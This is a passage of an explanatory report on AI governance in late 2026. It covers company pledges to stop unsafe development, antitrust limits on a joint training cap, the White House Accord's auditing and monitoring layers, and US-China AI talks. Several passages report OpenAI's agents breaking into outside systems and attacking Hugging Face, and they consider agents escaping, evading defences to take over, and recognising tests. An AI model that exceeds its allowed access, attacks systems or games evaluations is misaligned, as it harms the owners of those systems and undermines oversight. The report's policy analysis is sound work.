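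They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every leading company should be willing to say the same. In his essay, Amodei similarly promises to stop if he comes to believe AI cannot be built safely. Neither company has said what evidence would convince it to stop.

In September, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Altman said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an argument that the work will be safe, before any large RL run that it expects to make a model much more capable (The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). Of all the voluntary measures, this comes closest to covering the training that the theoretical argument warns about. It also applies before training begins, when most tests cannot be run. But OpenAI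 both writes and approves the safety case, so a rival cannot know how demanding the standard is.

### Does competition law prevent an agreement?

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a deal to limit output as one of the plainest violations, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed a contract not to train models above a certain size, a court could see it as a limit on output, but the case would be unusual and the companies might win.

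The law is a much smaller obstacle to other kinds of cooperation. A company can postpone its own training run. Competitors can usually share information about safety incidents and develop technical standards, if they don't use that work to fix prices or exclude rivals. They can also jointly lobby for a law that would restrict them all.

The two chief executives can both be right. Amodei said in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman said companies did not need an antitrust exemption to begin giving the public confidence in their work. Companies need no exemption to use auditors and safety cases, but they probably should have one for a joint cap on training. The US government could provide some protection without a new statute, because the Defense Production Act lets it approve voluntary agreements between companies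 for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims.

Antitrust law therefore explains why the companies have not signed a joint cap better than why they have not proposed a number for one. Any company could publish the loss, compute or test result at which it thinks everyone should stop, and ask the government to make that limit law.

### The White House Accord

The most formal joint commitment by companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Despite its name, it concerns AI in general. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promises four layers of control: monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team with the power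 to ensure that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and oversight by an independent board committee. The controls are also meant to stop models from breaking into computer systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Trump called the pact "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it has no penalties and does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. The text says that turning these steps into law might later make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the pact was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

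The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates:

| By | Each company is to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
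| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Outsiders will be able to see whether the companies announce their plans on time. They may learn little else, because the auditors and evaluators report to the companies' own boards, and the auditors have no deadline. AI auditors under the Accord also have no agreed standard to apply, whereas accounting firms, which are also paid by the companies they audit, work to public standards and can be sued for negligence.

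Internal teams help only if executives listen to them. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began attacking outside systems. A board committee with its own auditor might have heard those warnings. The Accord could be an improvement in that respect, though it doesn't slow anyone down.

The federal government also reviews some frontier models under a voluntary framework that supports a 2 June executive order. The framework was still confidential in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. Unless he does, the public and foreign governments cannot tell whether a review could lead to a model being held back.

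### The United Nations and the talks with China

Altman told the UN Security Council in September that developers should not train an AI system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control. This would be a stricter standard than anything in the Accord, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer before training starts. But the speech created no obligation for OpenAI or anyone else.

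Trump ruled out restraint in his UN remarks that month, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he has also rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Without the United States, the UN could still host discussions and help with technical standards, but it could hardly limit the companies that train most of the leading models.

The United States and China have gone a little further in bilateral talks. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments confirmed this. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American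 one. Neither text mentions a limit on training.

Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the country led China by at least a year and that whoever is ahead has no reason to open up their work, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. These remarks fit a government in the earlier game that expects to win and thinks catastrophe is unlikely. Such a government would race even if it were certain that China would hold back, so Chinese promises alone would not change its mind.

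Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). At the meeting, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

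Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. Export controls slow Chinese developers, which may let American developers be more careful, but they also make China less likely to let American inspectors count its chips.

An incident channel would be useful if an agent escaped and began attacking computers in both countries, since each government might otherwise suspect the other. But governments can share only what they know, and OpenAI didn't connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. For the channel to work in a fast-moving emergency, companies would have to detect incidents sooner and report them immediately.

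### Where development would have to stop

None of the main commitments of late 2026 names an amount of RL at which development must stop. None gives a measurable level of capability either:

| Step | Status | What outsiders can check | Level at which development must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delayed pretraining | Voluntary, under way | Very little | None; Anthropic decides when to resume |
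| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary trial | Very little | None; it delays one use of a model |
| Amodei's five principles | Proposal for a law | Whether Anthropic backs a bill | Left to a regulator |
| Altman and Brockman's limit | Proposal for a shared standard | OpenAI's published loss figures | Left to negotiation |
| OpenAI's safety cases for RL | Company practice | Very little | Not disclosed |
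| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge | Whether companies announce plans on time | None |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Agreed by both governments | Whether meetings take place | None |

An older policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, did require the company to halt development of a model with a "critical" capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. For AI research, one sign of a critical capability would be OpenAI making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. METR's estimate for Anthropic, about twice the earlier speed, is well below this fivefold speedup, although the companies and baselines differ.

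That threshold is unusually concrete, and an outside evaluator could measure it. But OpenAI could change its own framework, which also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Altman has since said that such frameworks focused on releasing finished models and that the industry needs new tools for the development stage.

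State law could make some of these promises enforceable. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that included a stopping point in its framework could be penalized for ignoring it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California and keeps a separate policy of its own. A company could show that it meant its promises by moving them from its own policy into the framework it wrote for California.

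### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first, that the benefits are very large, and that he believes AI can be built safely.

Only the second and third reasons apply to a pause that includes China. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause if everyone who mattered took part. The answer would show how much of the disagreement is about diplomacy and how much is about the danger itself. Mowshowitz also says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would notice if he was wrong. The belief may be correct, but the case for pacing instead of stopping depends heavily on it.

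Representative Greg Casar replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and pointed to the bill he and Senator Sanders had introduced. Sanders compared the situation to driving towards a cliff, where slowing down is not enough. ControlAI, the group behind the UK bill, likewise argues that a slower route to a system nobody can control still leads to that system. This is clearly right if the danger point is fixed. Amodei would answer that safety research can move it, and that a slower approach gives researchers time to do so.

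The two sides also disagree about what should happen when nobody knows whether a model is safe. A ban keeps the developer from proceeding. Under Amodei's plan, a regulator could block the model only after deciding that the risk was unacceptable or the safeguards too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators cannot make that judgement reliably, because scientists do not know how to predict what a model might do. They fear that companies would carry on as dangerously as before "with a stamp of approval". Their objection is strong as long as models can recognise tests. It would be weaker if the law required developers to prove that a training run was safe, as Altman proposed at the UN, but that law might amount to a ban while no such proof was possible.

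Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued in December 2026 that a binding treaty was unlikely for now and proposed an international standards body. That autumn's diplomacy supports his forecast, since the American president has ruled out slowing AI development and the two governments have so far agreed mainly to talk. In 2023, Trager and colleagues described how standards could be enforced without a single grand treaty. An international body would certify countries whose regulation met its standards, and members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries.

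A standards body could start by deciding how to count discarded rollouts, how to compare losses between companies, and what records of reinforcement learning a developer must keep, without settling how much compute is dangerous. Companies now do all of this differently, and a later limit would be unenforceable without common rules. But work on measurement could go on for years and take the place of choosing the limit.

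In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reject the choice between preparing for superintelligence and defending the status quo. They expect AI to be transformative but think people and organisations will adapt to it slowly, and that this will determine the pace of its effects more than AI capability will. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it leads to superintelligence. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence.

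Resilience is useful wherever the danger point is. Better-defended computers, laboratories and power grids would lower an agent's chance of a takeover, and governments can improve them without China's consent or any estimate of RL compute. But defences take years to build, and METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop AI progress within 12 months. If an agent could learn to get past new defences faster than people could install them, resilience would give governments some time, but they would still need a way to stop the training run.
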